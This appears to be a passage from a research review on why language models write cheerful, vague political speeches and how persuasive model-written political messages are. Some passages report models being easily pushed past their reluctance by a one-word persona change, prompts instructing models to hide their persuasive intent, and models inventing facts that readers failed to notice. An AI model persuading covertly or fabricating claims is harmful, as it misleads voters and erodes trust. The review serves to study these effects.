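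Training can also strengthen a tendency that already exists. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. Most of the components that most influenced sycophancy were the same in both versions, but in one of the two groups of components, the strongest ten had more than twice as much effect after the extra training. Positivity may have developed in a similar way, in which case human writing and later training would both be partly responsible.

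### Drift towards neutral summaries

In summarisation, preference training seems to make writing more neutral rather than more cheerful. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to summarise Reddit posts and news stories. After the models had learned from example summaries, the sentiment scores of their own summaries had a variance of 0.210. Preference training with a standard form of RLHF reduced this to between 0.073 and 0.184, depending on the settings. Direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues' method of reaching the same solution without a separate reward model, reduced it to between 0.141 and 0.168.

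Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and found the ones from the preference-trained models more neutral. This is better evidence of neutrality than a fall in variance, which would also occur if the summaries all became equally positive.

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to the penalty for straying from the original model, but their results don't fit this explanation well. According to the formula, a higher $\beta$ should keep a model closer to the original, whose summaries varied the most, yet the variance fell as $\beta$ rose. They also state that the penalty accounts for about 82 per cent of the suppression of emotional words. But in their results, the positive and negative shares for each part of the training objective add up to 100 per cent, so the 82 per cent appears to be the negative share of the penalty's own influence. The equivalent figure for the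 reward model is 58 per cent.

Whatever makes summaries drift towards a neutral tone, models can still write cheerful speeches, because preference training favours what earns high rewards in each task. A summary of an angry post should be accurate, while raters may expect a presidential address to inspire. Huber and Niklaus found that models made English arguments slightly more neutral, which also suggests that the effect on tone depends on the task.

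### Rules against attacks

Developers also train models to avoid abusive and inflammatory text, which may discourage them from attacking political opponents. This could explain why generated State of the Union addresses contain so little blame. But it is a poor explanation for their extra positive words, which account for most of the gap in tone.

The closest evidence is about how models react to attacks, not how they write them. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half of the tweets used name-calling, slogans, loaded language or appeals to fear. Each model was prompted to act as a typical social media user and rate how likely it was to endorse each tweet, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.92 for tweets without these techniques and 2.10 for tweets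 with them, and name-calling and slogans generally had the lowest ratings. For extracts from news articles, the averages were much closer, at 3.18 without the techniques and 3.05 with them.

When the prompt described the user as right-leaning, both kinds of tweet averaged 3.43. That single word removed the models' reluctance, much as Trump's name made Gemini 1.5 Pro's tweets negative. If safety training causes the reluctance, it seems to set a default that users can easily override.

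Antelmi and colleagues suggest safety and instruction training as an explanation, but they didn't test base models. Tweets with insults and slogans may also have taken more extreme positions, which could be why the models rated them lower. The low ratings for slogans complicate the explanation further, because many slogans are stock phrases that aren't hostile. A model can apparently rate such phrases poorly in other people's tweets and still use many of them in its own speeches.

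### Prompts with few facts

A model that has no information about Mill Street must either invent details or write in generalities. None of these studies tested this cause directly. Missing facts may explain vagueness better than they explain tone, since the generated addresses in Savoy's six-president study were very positive even though the prompts contained the real addresses.

The settings that control how a program selects words can make vagueness worse. Suppose that real speeches follow the words "we will repair" with one of 600 particular places, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent, or one of four general phrases, such as "our nation's roads", each with a probability of 10 per cent. For simplicity, each place or phrase counts as one token. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these probabilities perfectly names a place 60 per cent of the time. At Savoy's temperature of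 0.5, it does so only 1.5 per cent of the time, because that setting squares the probabilities, which almost eliminates the rare options. His top-p setting would remove the places altogether.

A speech could thus become vague even if nothing in the model's training favoured vagueness. But low temperature can't fully explain positive tone, because GPT-4o's imitations of Obama's tweets were very positive even at a temperature of 1.

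### A test that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment would compare the same model at three stages: as a base model, after it has learned from example answers, and after preference training. Comparing only the first and last stages would mix the effects of the two later steps. Krasitskii and colleagues compared the last two stages for summaries, and researchers could do the same for speeches.

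Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so each version of the model should continue the same opening lines of a speech. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* took a similar approach, giving the base model plain text to complete and the trained model the same phrasing in its usual chat format. The comparison would need hundreds of different political prompts rather than many drafts from a few. Half the prompts should include facts such as the cost of the repairs, and some should call for a speech about an opponent. The temperature should be 1 and the speeches similar in length.

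Each cause would produce a different result, so a test should count positive and negative words separately, and count names and figures as well. People should also rate a sample of the speeches without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Positive human writing | The base model's speeches are already more positive than politicians' speeches |
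| Preference training | Positive words increase, or names and figures decrease, mostly at the last stage |
| Safety rules | Blame decreases, especially in speeches about opponents, but positive words hardly change |
| Too few facts | Every version writes more specifically when the prompt contains facts |

More than one of these causes could apply. Safety rules would be the hardest to isolate, because developers often teach them through preference training. To separate the two, researchers could do the preference training themselves, once with ordinary ratings and once with ratings balanced so that cheerful and sober drafts win equally often. If only the model trained on ordinary ratings wrote more cheerful speeches than before, the raters' taste for positive answers would be the cause.

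Ideally, the base model's training text would contain little chatbot writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively clean in this respect, but researchers would need a model they can train further themselves. They can't run the full test on GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its base version, so the results would apply directly only to open models.

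## Whether optimistic, symbolic or abstract wording persuades voters

Most research on whether optimistic, symbolic or abstract wording persuades people uses messages written by humans. It gives little reason to expect that such wording wins many votes by itself. The effects on the speaker's image are clearer. Attacking an opponent lowers opinions of the attacker, and abstract language makes a speaker seem more powerful.

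### Optimistic candidates and election results

The best-known evidence that optimism wins elections comes from the psychologists Harold Zullow and Martin Seligman, who in 1990 published an analysis of US presidential candidates' nomination acceptance speeches. According to Fortune (2016), the more optimistic candidate won nine of the ten elections from 1948 to 1984, and 18 of the 22 from 1900 to 1984. Larger gaps in optimism also went with larger victories.

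The researchers scored how each candidate explained bad events rather than counting cheerful words, so a speech with plenty of positive words could still score as pessimistic. They used a method described in *Pessimistic Explanatory Style in the Historical Record* (Zullow, Oettingen and colleagues, 1988), in which raters judge explanations without knowing whose they are. An explanation is pessimistic if it blames a bad event on something lasting and far-reaching. "The bridge closed because this country has forgotten how to build" is pessimistic, while "the bridge closed because inspectors found cracks in two beams" is not. One of the researchers, looking back in Valley News, describes the final score as pessimism about bad events multiplied by rumination, which is how much a candidate dwells on them.

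If optimism had nothing to do with winning, the more optimistic candidate would win 18 or more of 22 elections only about 0.2 per cent of the time:

$$P = \sum_{k=18}^{22} \binom{22}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.002.$$

This overstates the evidence, because the researchers already had the striking result for 1948 to 1984 before they examined the earlier elections. The 12 elections from 1900 to 1944 are a fairer test. The more optimistic candidate won nine of them, and chance alone would produce nine or more wins about 7 per cent of the time.

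The method has been less accurate since. *Optimism experts handicap the presidential election* (2008) reports that Barack Obama and John McCain had equal optimism scores six weeks before the election, which Obama won comfortably. In 2016, Hillary Clinton scored much higher on optimism than Donald Trump, who won the presidency although Clinton received more votes.

Even a perfect record would not show that optimistic wording wins votes. A candidate whose party was in power during an economic boom has more to be optimistic about and a better chance of winning, and 22 elections are too few to separate the effects of optimism from those of the economy, wars and incumbency. Valley News points out that Harry Truman, John Kennedy and Ronald Reagan all started behind in the polls, gave strongly optimistic speeches and won. That counts against the idea that candidates are optimistic because they are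 ahead, but the three may have had advantages that the early polls missed.

It is also unclear how optimism would help. The researchers suggested in 2008 that optimistic candidates inspire hope and try harder when challenged. If trying harder is what matters, a ghostwriter who makes a speech more optimistic will not make the candidate more likely to win.

### Attacks compared with positive messages

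Experiments on negative campaigning test tone better because researchers can assign messages at random. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 294 findings from 111 studies, which included experiments, surveys and analyses of real elections. Each finding compared a negative advertisement or campaign with one that was positive, neutral or less negative.

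To put the findings on one scale, they expressed each as a standardised difference,

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{negative}} - M_{\text{comparison}}}{s},$$

where the two $M$s are the average outcomes and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. If people rate a candidate at 45 after an attack and 50 after a positive message, and the standard deviation is 25, then $d$ is −0.2. The table gives their averages after corrections for sample size and imprecise measurement.

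| Outcome | Findings | Effect of a more negative message ($d$) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the message | 21 | +0.35 | Yes |
| Liking for the target | 31 | −0.14 | Barely |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 | Yes |
| Intended vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.02 | No |
| Actual vote for the attacker | 16 | −0.04 | No |
| Actual turnout | 36 | +0.03 | Yes |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 | Yes |

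Attacks hurt the target a little and seem to hurt the attacker at least as much, which would explain why they gain no votes on average. Only ten studies measured both effects, too few to show which is larger. According to a later summary by the Polarization Research Lab, any damage to the target occurs only at certain times and among a small share of voters, and its effect on votes generally fades.

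A positive message is therefore no worse than a negative one at winning votes, and it is better for the speaker's image. It is unclear whether adding more praise to an already positive speech would help, because few campaigns or experiments compare positive messages with even more positive ones. Most of the negative messages also attacked an opponent, so they provide little evidence about how voters react to a candidate who soberly describes a local issue, such as the state of the county's bridges, without attacking anyone.

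Across all 57 findings on intended and actual turnout, Lau and colleagues found that negative advertising had an average effect of practically zero. This contradicts the common worry that attacks keep people at home. One influential study had estimated that negative advertising cut turnout by 5 per cent. Lau and colleagues also found hints that attacks mobilise partisans and put off independents, but only nine studies tested this.

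### Emotional wording

Emotions may affect turnout and vote choice differently. In experiments political scientist Ted Brader published in 2005, campaign advertisements that stirred enthusiasm made people more willing to take part in politics, while those that stirred fear were more likely to change their vote. But Brader created these moods largely with music and pictures, so the results may not apply to the wording of a speech.

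Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, tested wording alone. They prepared 336 short arguments about 12 British policies, including a sugar tax, fracking and a third runway at Heathrow airport. For each policy they had one argument in favour and one against in each of 14 rhetorical styles, mostly adapted from real parliamentary debates. In June 2019, 3,317 people read pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one in each pair. Blumenau and Lauderdale turned these choices into a strength score for each argument, much as a reward model learns scores from raters' choices, and divided the score into three parts:

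$$\alpha = \delta + \mu + \nu.$$

Here $\delta$ reflects how popular that side of the issue is, $\mu$ is the average strength of the rhetorical style, and $\nu$ is whatever is specific to the argument.

Neither positive nor negative wording, measured with word lists across all the arguments, had a clear effect on an argument's strength. There was weak evidence that emotional words in general helped. Length was the only feature with a clear effect, with longer arguments doing somewhat better.

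People are poor judges of what changes their own minds, so Blumenau and Lauderdale checked the scores in a second experiment with 6,600 new participants. Each participant read a paragraph for a policy and a paragraph against it. Some saw strong arguments in favour and weak ones against, and others saw the reverse. Support for the sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second, and the gap exceeded ten points for five other policies. The choice of arguments can therefore affect support considerably, but counting their positive and negative words does little to predict which ones will work.

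### Campaigns' tests of their own advertisements

The largest collection of experiments on real campaign messages leads to a similar conclusion. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments included 617 video advertisements by 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Participants watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service video, for instance about texting while driving, and then reported how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not have made their advertisements look more effective by releasing only the successes.

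| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Spread of true effects (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The 2018 spread is the corrected figure from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Some advertisements clearly work better than others. If the true effects in the lower-level races of 2020 were normally distributed, about 95 per cent would lie between 0.2 and 2.2 points.

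Research assistants coded each advertisement for features that scholars and campaign consultants consider important, such as whether it was positive or negative, whether it aimed to arouse anger or enthusiasm, and whether it gave facts about the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues then tested whether these features predicted success. In 38 of 39 comparisons, either the direction of the relationship or its statistical significance changed from one set of elections to another. In the one exception, "pushier" advertisements made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 races, but the same was not true of vote choice, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

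Together, the main features explained between 0 and 39 per cent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the elections. Even 39 per cent would help a campaign only if the same features worked again at the next election, and they generally did not. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend testing advertisements. In their simulations of a typical US Senate race, a campaign did best by spending 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on experiments to find its strongest advertisement.

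This study is a limited test of optimistic wording because the advertisements' features were not randomly assigned, so positive advertisements may have differed from negative ones in many other ways. All the campaigns were also Democratic or left-leaning, and videos persuade through pictures and music as well as words. Still, a large and general advantage for positive messages should have shown up in 617 advertisements.

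The effects in the table are also much larger than they would be in a real campaign, where people half-watch an advertisement and vote weeks later. For the lower-level races of 2020, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that effects in surveys were about 100 times as large as in the field. Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact almost never persuades meaningful numbers of people in general elections between a Republican and a Democrat.

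The best estimate is that optimistic wording has an average effect on votes close to zero, and no group of voters is known to respond to it reliably. A speaker who praises instead of attacking will probably be better liked. An enthusiastic message may encourage participation among people who already agree with it, but the evidence for that comes mainly from pictures and music.

### National symbols and appeals to values

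The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the classic account of political symbols in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He distinguished referential symbols, which point to something people can check, such as accident statistics, from condensation symbols, which pack emotions such as patriotic pride or fear into a single word, object or event. "Eleven minutes longer to reach the hospital" is referential, while "the promise of America" is a condensation symbol.

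Edelman thought condensation symbols mainly reassure people. For example, a law that promises to control monopolies may satisfy the public even if the authorities barely enforce it, while well-organised companies keep getting what they want. On this view, a stirring speech about renewing the nation could make people stop asking when the Mill Street bridge will reopen. An experiment that only measured support for repairing the bridge would miss that effect, because people could support the repairs as much as before but pay less attention to them.

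Some experiments seemed to show that symbols also directly affect votes. The psychologists Travis Carter, Melissa Ferguson and Ran Hassin reported in 2011 that a small American flag in the corner of an online survey moved people towards the Republican Party, and that the shift was still detectable eight months later. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated another flag experiment from the same paper, along with a dozen other experiments, on 36 samples of participants. Most of the other effects replicated, but the flag had almost no effect. Neither result directly tests symbolic wording, because glimpsing a flag is very different from hearing a speech about freedom.

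Blumenau and Lauderdale came closer to testing this with one of their 14 styles, the appeal to national greatness. These arguments described the United Kingdom as a world leader, called it "great" or invoked British values. On average they were the third most persuasive, behind appeals to experts and arguments about costs and benefits, though most styles were too close to rank with confidence. Results also varied a lot by issue. Appeals to national greatness were fairly persuasive against fracking but worked poorly against expanding Heathrow.

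This is mild evidence that patriotic appeals persuade voters, but an argument such as "Britain leads the world in this field" combines a patriotic symbol with a claim about policy, and people may have responded to the claim. Blumenau and Lauderdale also considered testing appeals to freedom, but found it too hard to write one for every issue. A language model can put "freedom" into a speech about almost anything, as the cheerful bridge passage shows, but the word may add little to the case for most policies.

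Appeals to fairness and morality ranked near the middle of the 14 styles. Their effect may depend on matching the value to the audience. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2015 that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that same-sex couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. The national symbol probably helped because it linked an unfamiliar position to something these readers already valued. A generic mention of America in a speech to people who already agree would not make that link.

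A campaign can therefore expect national symbols to shift opinions slightly on average, with large differences between issues. The effect may be larger among people who care about the symbol but doubt the policy. These experiments did not measure turnout, and nobody has shown that the number of symbolic words in a speech matters in itself.

### Abstract language and the speaker's image

Abstract language has a clearer effect, but on how people see the speaker. *Using Abstract Language Signals Power* (Wakslak, Smith and Han, 2014) reports a series of experiments comparing statements that gave the gist or meaning of an event with statements that gave its details. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people rated politicians as more powerful and more like leaders when the quotations attributed to them were abstract. The effect on perceived power appeared throughout the series,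 but there was no similarly consistent effect on how warm or competent the speaker seemed.

One possible reason is that powerful people do speak more abstractly. San Francisco State University describes a study that used concreteness scores to compare speeches in the US Congress from 2001 to 2017. Senators used more abstract language than members of the House of Representatives, who have less power individually. But the Senate also has different duties, such as debating treaties and judicial appointments, which may call for more abstract words than a local spending project does.

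Palmeira argues in *Abstract language signals power, but also lack of action orientation* that concrete speech can bring benefits comparable to those of powerful-sounding abstract speech, because people associate abstract thinking with setting big goals and concrete thinking with carrying them out. A mayor who talks about replacing two beams by October may seem more likely to get a bridge open than one who talks about "renewing our infrastructure", though the second may seem more like a future president. Which impression wins more votes presumably depends on the office and on what voters think is going wrong.

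The British arguments offer some support for being specific. Appeals to named experts and arguments about costs, benefits and side effects were among the more persuasive styles, while metaphors and personal attacks were the weakest. Blumenau and Lauderdale interpret this as a preference for substance over striking language. But the result supports informative arguments more than concrete words, because an argument about costs can use many abstract nouns and a metaphor can be concrete.

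### Vague promises

Abstract wording can also leave voters unsure what a candidate will do. In theory, whether that costs votes depends on their attitude to risk. Suppose that the possible levels of public services run from 1 (a large cut) to 7 (a large increase), and that a voter wants 4, no change. One candidate promises 6. Another promises an increase without saying how much, which could mean 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. If the voter's dissatisfaction $L$ grows with the square of the distance from 4, then

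$$L_{\text{precise}} = 2^2 = 4, \qquad L_{\text{vague}} = \frac{1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2}{3} \approx 4.7,$$

and the voter prefers the precise candidate. If dissatisfaction grows in direct proportion to distance, both candidates score 2 and the voter is indifferent. A voter who enjoys a gamble may prefer the vague one.

In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) asked 1,001 American adults in August 2007 to choose between a vague candidate and a precise one. Half of them saw candidates labeled A and B, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican. Across all the scenarios, people chose the vague candidate about half the time. In *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, Tiemann (2025) repeated the test on 1,593 German voters, using two unnamed parties on a left-right scale. The most informative cases are those where both options were equally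 far from the voter's own position.

| Share choosing the vague option | US, no party labels | US, party labels | Germany, no party labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both options centred on the same position | 32% | 50% | 51% |
| Options on opposite sides of the voter | 64% | 62% | 50% |

The German results support the general conclusion that vagueness does not hurt a candidate, but they do not reproduce the specific patterns in the American data. Without party labels, Americans disliked a vague candidate who stood at the same point as a precise one, and liked a vague candidate on the opposite side. Germans were indifferent in both cases. Tiemann also showed 793 voters the same pair of party positions twice, once with both precise and once with one of them vague. More than 84 per cent made the same choice both times, about 7 per cent switched away from the vague party and about 8 per cent switched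 to it.

Party labels gave vague candidates an extra advantage in the American study. Voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was closer to their views than the evidence justified, but they did not assume that a vague candidate from the other party was further away. To estimate the overall effect, Tomz and Van Houweling replaced some vague candidates with precise ones at the middle of the same range and looked at which voters switched. With party labels, vague candidates gained a net 2.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from zero to 4.

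In these tests, voters always knew the range of positions that the vague candidate might hold. A speech about freedom and opportunity may not convey even that range. In Tiemann's last experiment, which comes closer to this situation, some voters read about a party that had avoided a clear position, and others read about one divided into rival camps. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced support for the party. The descriptions also sounded like criticism, so voters may have been punishing evasion and infighting as well as the lack of information. In real campaigns, though, opponents and journalists make the same kind of criticism.

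Studies of more realistic cases have mixed results. Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, used Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 Democratic primary as a test case. Vagueness gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some participants and made people view her less favourably relative to Donald Trump. By contrast, Wagner, in *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences*, ran laboratory elections in which candidates often chose ambiguous platforms and won notable support with them. Tiemann also describes a 2023 experiment with 22,000 people in 14 countries, in which the effect of vague party statements about European integration depended on the kind of vagueness and the context.

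A vague promise therefore usually has little effect on votes as long as people can tell roughly where the candidate stands. It is safest with the candidate's own party, whose supporters tend to read their own preferences into it, and riskiest when a rival can present it as evasion. The cheerful bridge speech might do well at a party rally but badly in a debate against someone who knows what the repairs cost.

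## Experiments on the persuasive effect of model-written political messages

In experiments, political messages written by language models change people's opinions, often by more than campaign advertisements or skilled human persuaders. Models seem to persuade mainly by making factual claims. There is much less evidence about tone, because none of the experiments below varied only how optimistic or abstract a message was.

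### How much models change opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues and 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the position again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

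A speech is a fixed text, so the groups that read a 200-word message are more relevant here than those that had a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than its written message, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. The figures for GPT-4.5 imply a similar effect.

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* describes an experiment in which a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100.

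Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models with a campaign video. In August 2025, some Americans watched a short video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the same proposal with one of four models. The video raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3. The comparison favored the models, though, because the video lasted 43 seconds, while the models typically wrote about 600 words and could answer objections.

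Models seem to persuade people only when instructed to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a large persuasive effect when a model was told to argue for one side, but none when it provided information in its usual way.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against the toughest human competition in these experiments. The human persuaders had cash incentives to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance.

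| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

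This lead over humans is fairly new. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, summarises a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 which found that AI was on average about as persuasive as people.

### Eight ways to argue

The 2025 experiments also tested how models should argue. In each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic one just told it to be as persuasive as possible. The others asked it to:

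- provide facts and evidence
- tell stories
- reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values
- draw out the listener's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing
- show that other people agree
- use the rhetoric of parliamentary debate
- choose freely among all these strategies

The information prompt moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. No other strategy beat the basic prompt by more than 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

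The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts must have caused these differences. It is less clear which part of a prompt mattered. Of the eight prompts, moral reframing comes closest to a test of framing. It did poorly, whereas patriotic arguments for same-sex marriage had earlier succeeded among conservatives. But a model that devotes its replies to the listener's values has less room for evidence, so moral reframing may have done poorly because the replies lacked facts.

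The information prompt has a similar problem. Its full text, which Chen and colleagues reprint, also includes an instruction to build "a logical case rather than using emotional appeals", so any gain from this prompt could come from adding facts, removing emotion, or both.

### The number of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the models' success to information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The sober bridge passage from the beginning contains at least five such claims, including the month of the closure and the cost of the repairs, while the cheerful passage contains none that a fact-checker could readily check.

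Across the eight prompts, information density and persuasion had a correlation of 0.76, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. With only eight prompts, the correlation is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.99). It also doesn't establish that adding claims makes a message more persuasive, because the researchers randomised the prompts and not the number of claims.

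Another part of the same study suggests that the number of claims only partly explains persuasion. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. For two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, possibly tone. Comparing the LIWC scores of the chosen and rejected replies would be an easy way to check.

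The 2026 contest with debaters provides better evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues experimentally limited how much the AI could write. Without limits, it replied almost instantly with 294 words on average. In the limited version, it wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds, much like a debater. The average number of claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

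If every claim added 0.30 points, removing 25 of them would have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the actual drop was 4.2. One explanation is that later claims add less than earlier ones. The limit also changed length and speed, which may have their own effects. People who talked to the limited version rated it about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower for enjoyment and for feeling understood. This is consistent with the limit mainly reducing the information the AI provided, though it evidently also made the AI less pleasant to talk to.

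### The cost in accuracy

Asking models for more facts also made them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62 per cent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with the other prompts. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent. A separate model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

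False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. But people don't notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Requiring accuracy would probably weaken a message more when the case for it is poor. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, but telling them to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote a conspiracy. A campaign whose case is supported by the facts might lose very little persuasive power under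 the same rule.

### Taking the facts out

If facts account for most of a model's persuasive effect, a model that can't use them should persuade less. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* with people who believed a conspiracy theory. In the main experiment, 1,290 Americans rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which GPT-4 argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

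| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard one. However, the test could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points or more.

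When the AI couldn't use facts, it told many more stories, used more metaphors and appealed more often to empathy, according to ratings by GPT-4o. The conversation still lost about two-thirds of its persuasive effect, so these techniques did not make up for the missing facts.

Chen and colleagues point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make its writing worse in general, which could explain some of the loss. The result may also not apply to policy questions. Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, which facts can contradict, but whether the state should spend money on a bridge depends partly on what people value, and moving language may matter more there.

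The short replies contained about a third fewer claims than the standard version (18 instead of 26 per conversation) but were not detectably less persuasive. This counts against the theory that more claims are always better. A few relevant facts may be enough if they answer the reasons people give for their beliefs.

A second experiment used GPT-5.2 and tested whether conversation was necessary. A single message tailored to each person's stated reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. A written message can therefore have most of the effect of a conversation, but a speech to the whole nation can't address each listener's reasons.

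### What happened when models made fewer moral appeals

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison between a plain prompt and the information prompt on four newer models. Each model argued against a participant's view on the minimum wage or on tuition fees for illegal immigrants. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations on ten rhetorical features, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). Each cell in the table gives the figure for the plain prompt, then the one for the information prompt.

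| Model | Appeals to morals and values | Sources and numbers | Effect on share of people agreeing (points) | Effect on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.4 → 2.6 | 2.3 → 4.6 | 17.4 → 20.3 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.0 → 2.2 | 1.8 → 4.8 | 20.4 → 11.0 | 0.68 → 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 | 3.0 → 2.3 | 1.5 → 4.0 | 15.9 → 13.6 | 0.48 → 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 3.2 → 2.6 | 2.2 → 4.8 | 10.4 → 13.7 | 0.33 → 0.50 |

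The information prompt changed the rhetoric of all four models in the same direction, but its effect on persuasion varied. Claude and Grok became more persuasive, GPT-5 became much less so, and the result for Gemini depends on the measure. The margins of error are wide, so the gain for Claude could be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss as chance because GPT-4.1 had fallen similarly in August, from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

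These results contradict the simple advice to ask a model for facts, but they don't support the opposite advice either. Claude made far fewer moral appeals under the information prompt and persuaded at least as well. GPT-5 cut its moral appeals by about as much and lost nearly half of its persuasive effect, but it also asked fewer questions about people's circumstances, hedged more and less often urged them to act.

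The prompts differ in more than how they treat facts. The plain prompt asks for concise replies, unlike the information prompt. The information prompt also instructs the model to conceal that it is trying to persuade, while one model given the plain prompt began by introducing itself as an AI designed to persuade.

Chen and colleagues also examined which features were associated with larger changes of opinion across all the conversations. Each additional point in the rating for moral appeals was associated with a 0.04-point larger change on the five-point scale. Even if moral appeals caused the larger change, GPT-5's 0.9-point reduction in the rating would explain only 0.04 of the 0.24 points it lost in persuasive effect. Sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion.

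Urging people to act, for instance by calling a representative, had the strongest association with persuasion, at 0.38 points. Chen and colleagues warn that these associations may not be causal, because a participant's responses can affect what the model writes. Models probably urge action on people who have already agreed with them. In one of the published examples, the model tells the participant to contact representatives only after writing "Great, glad we're on the same page!" Rebutting people may have gone with less persuasion because a model has more to rebut when someone resists.

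A human reviewer's ratings of moral appeals in 100 conversations correlated at only 0.56 with GPT-5.2's. The ten features also left out optimism and patriotic symbolism, which are different from appeals to fairness.

### Indirect evidence about tone

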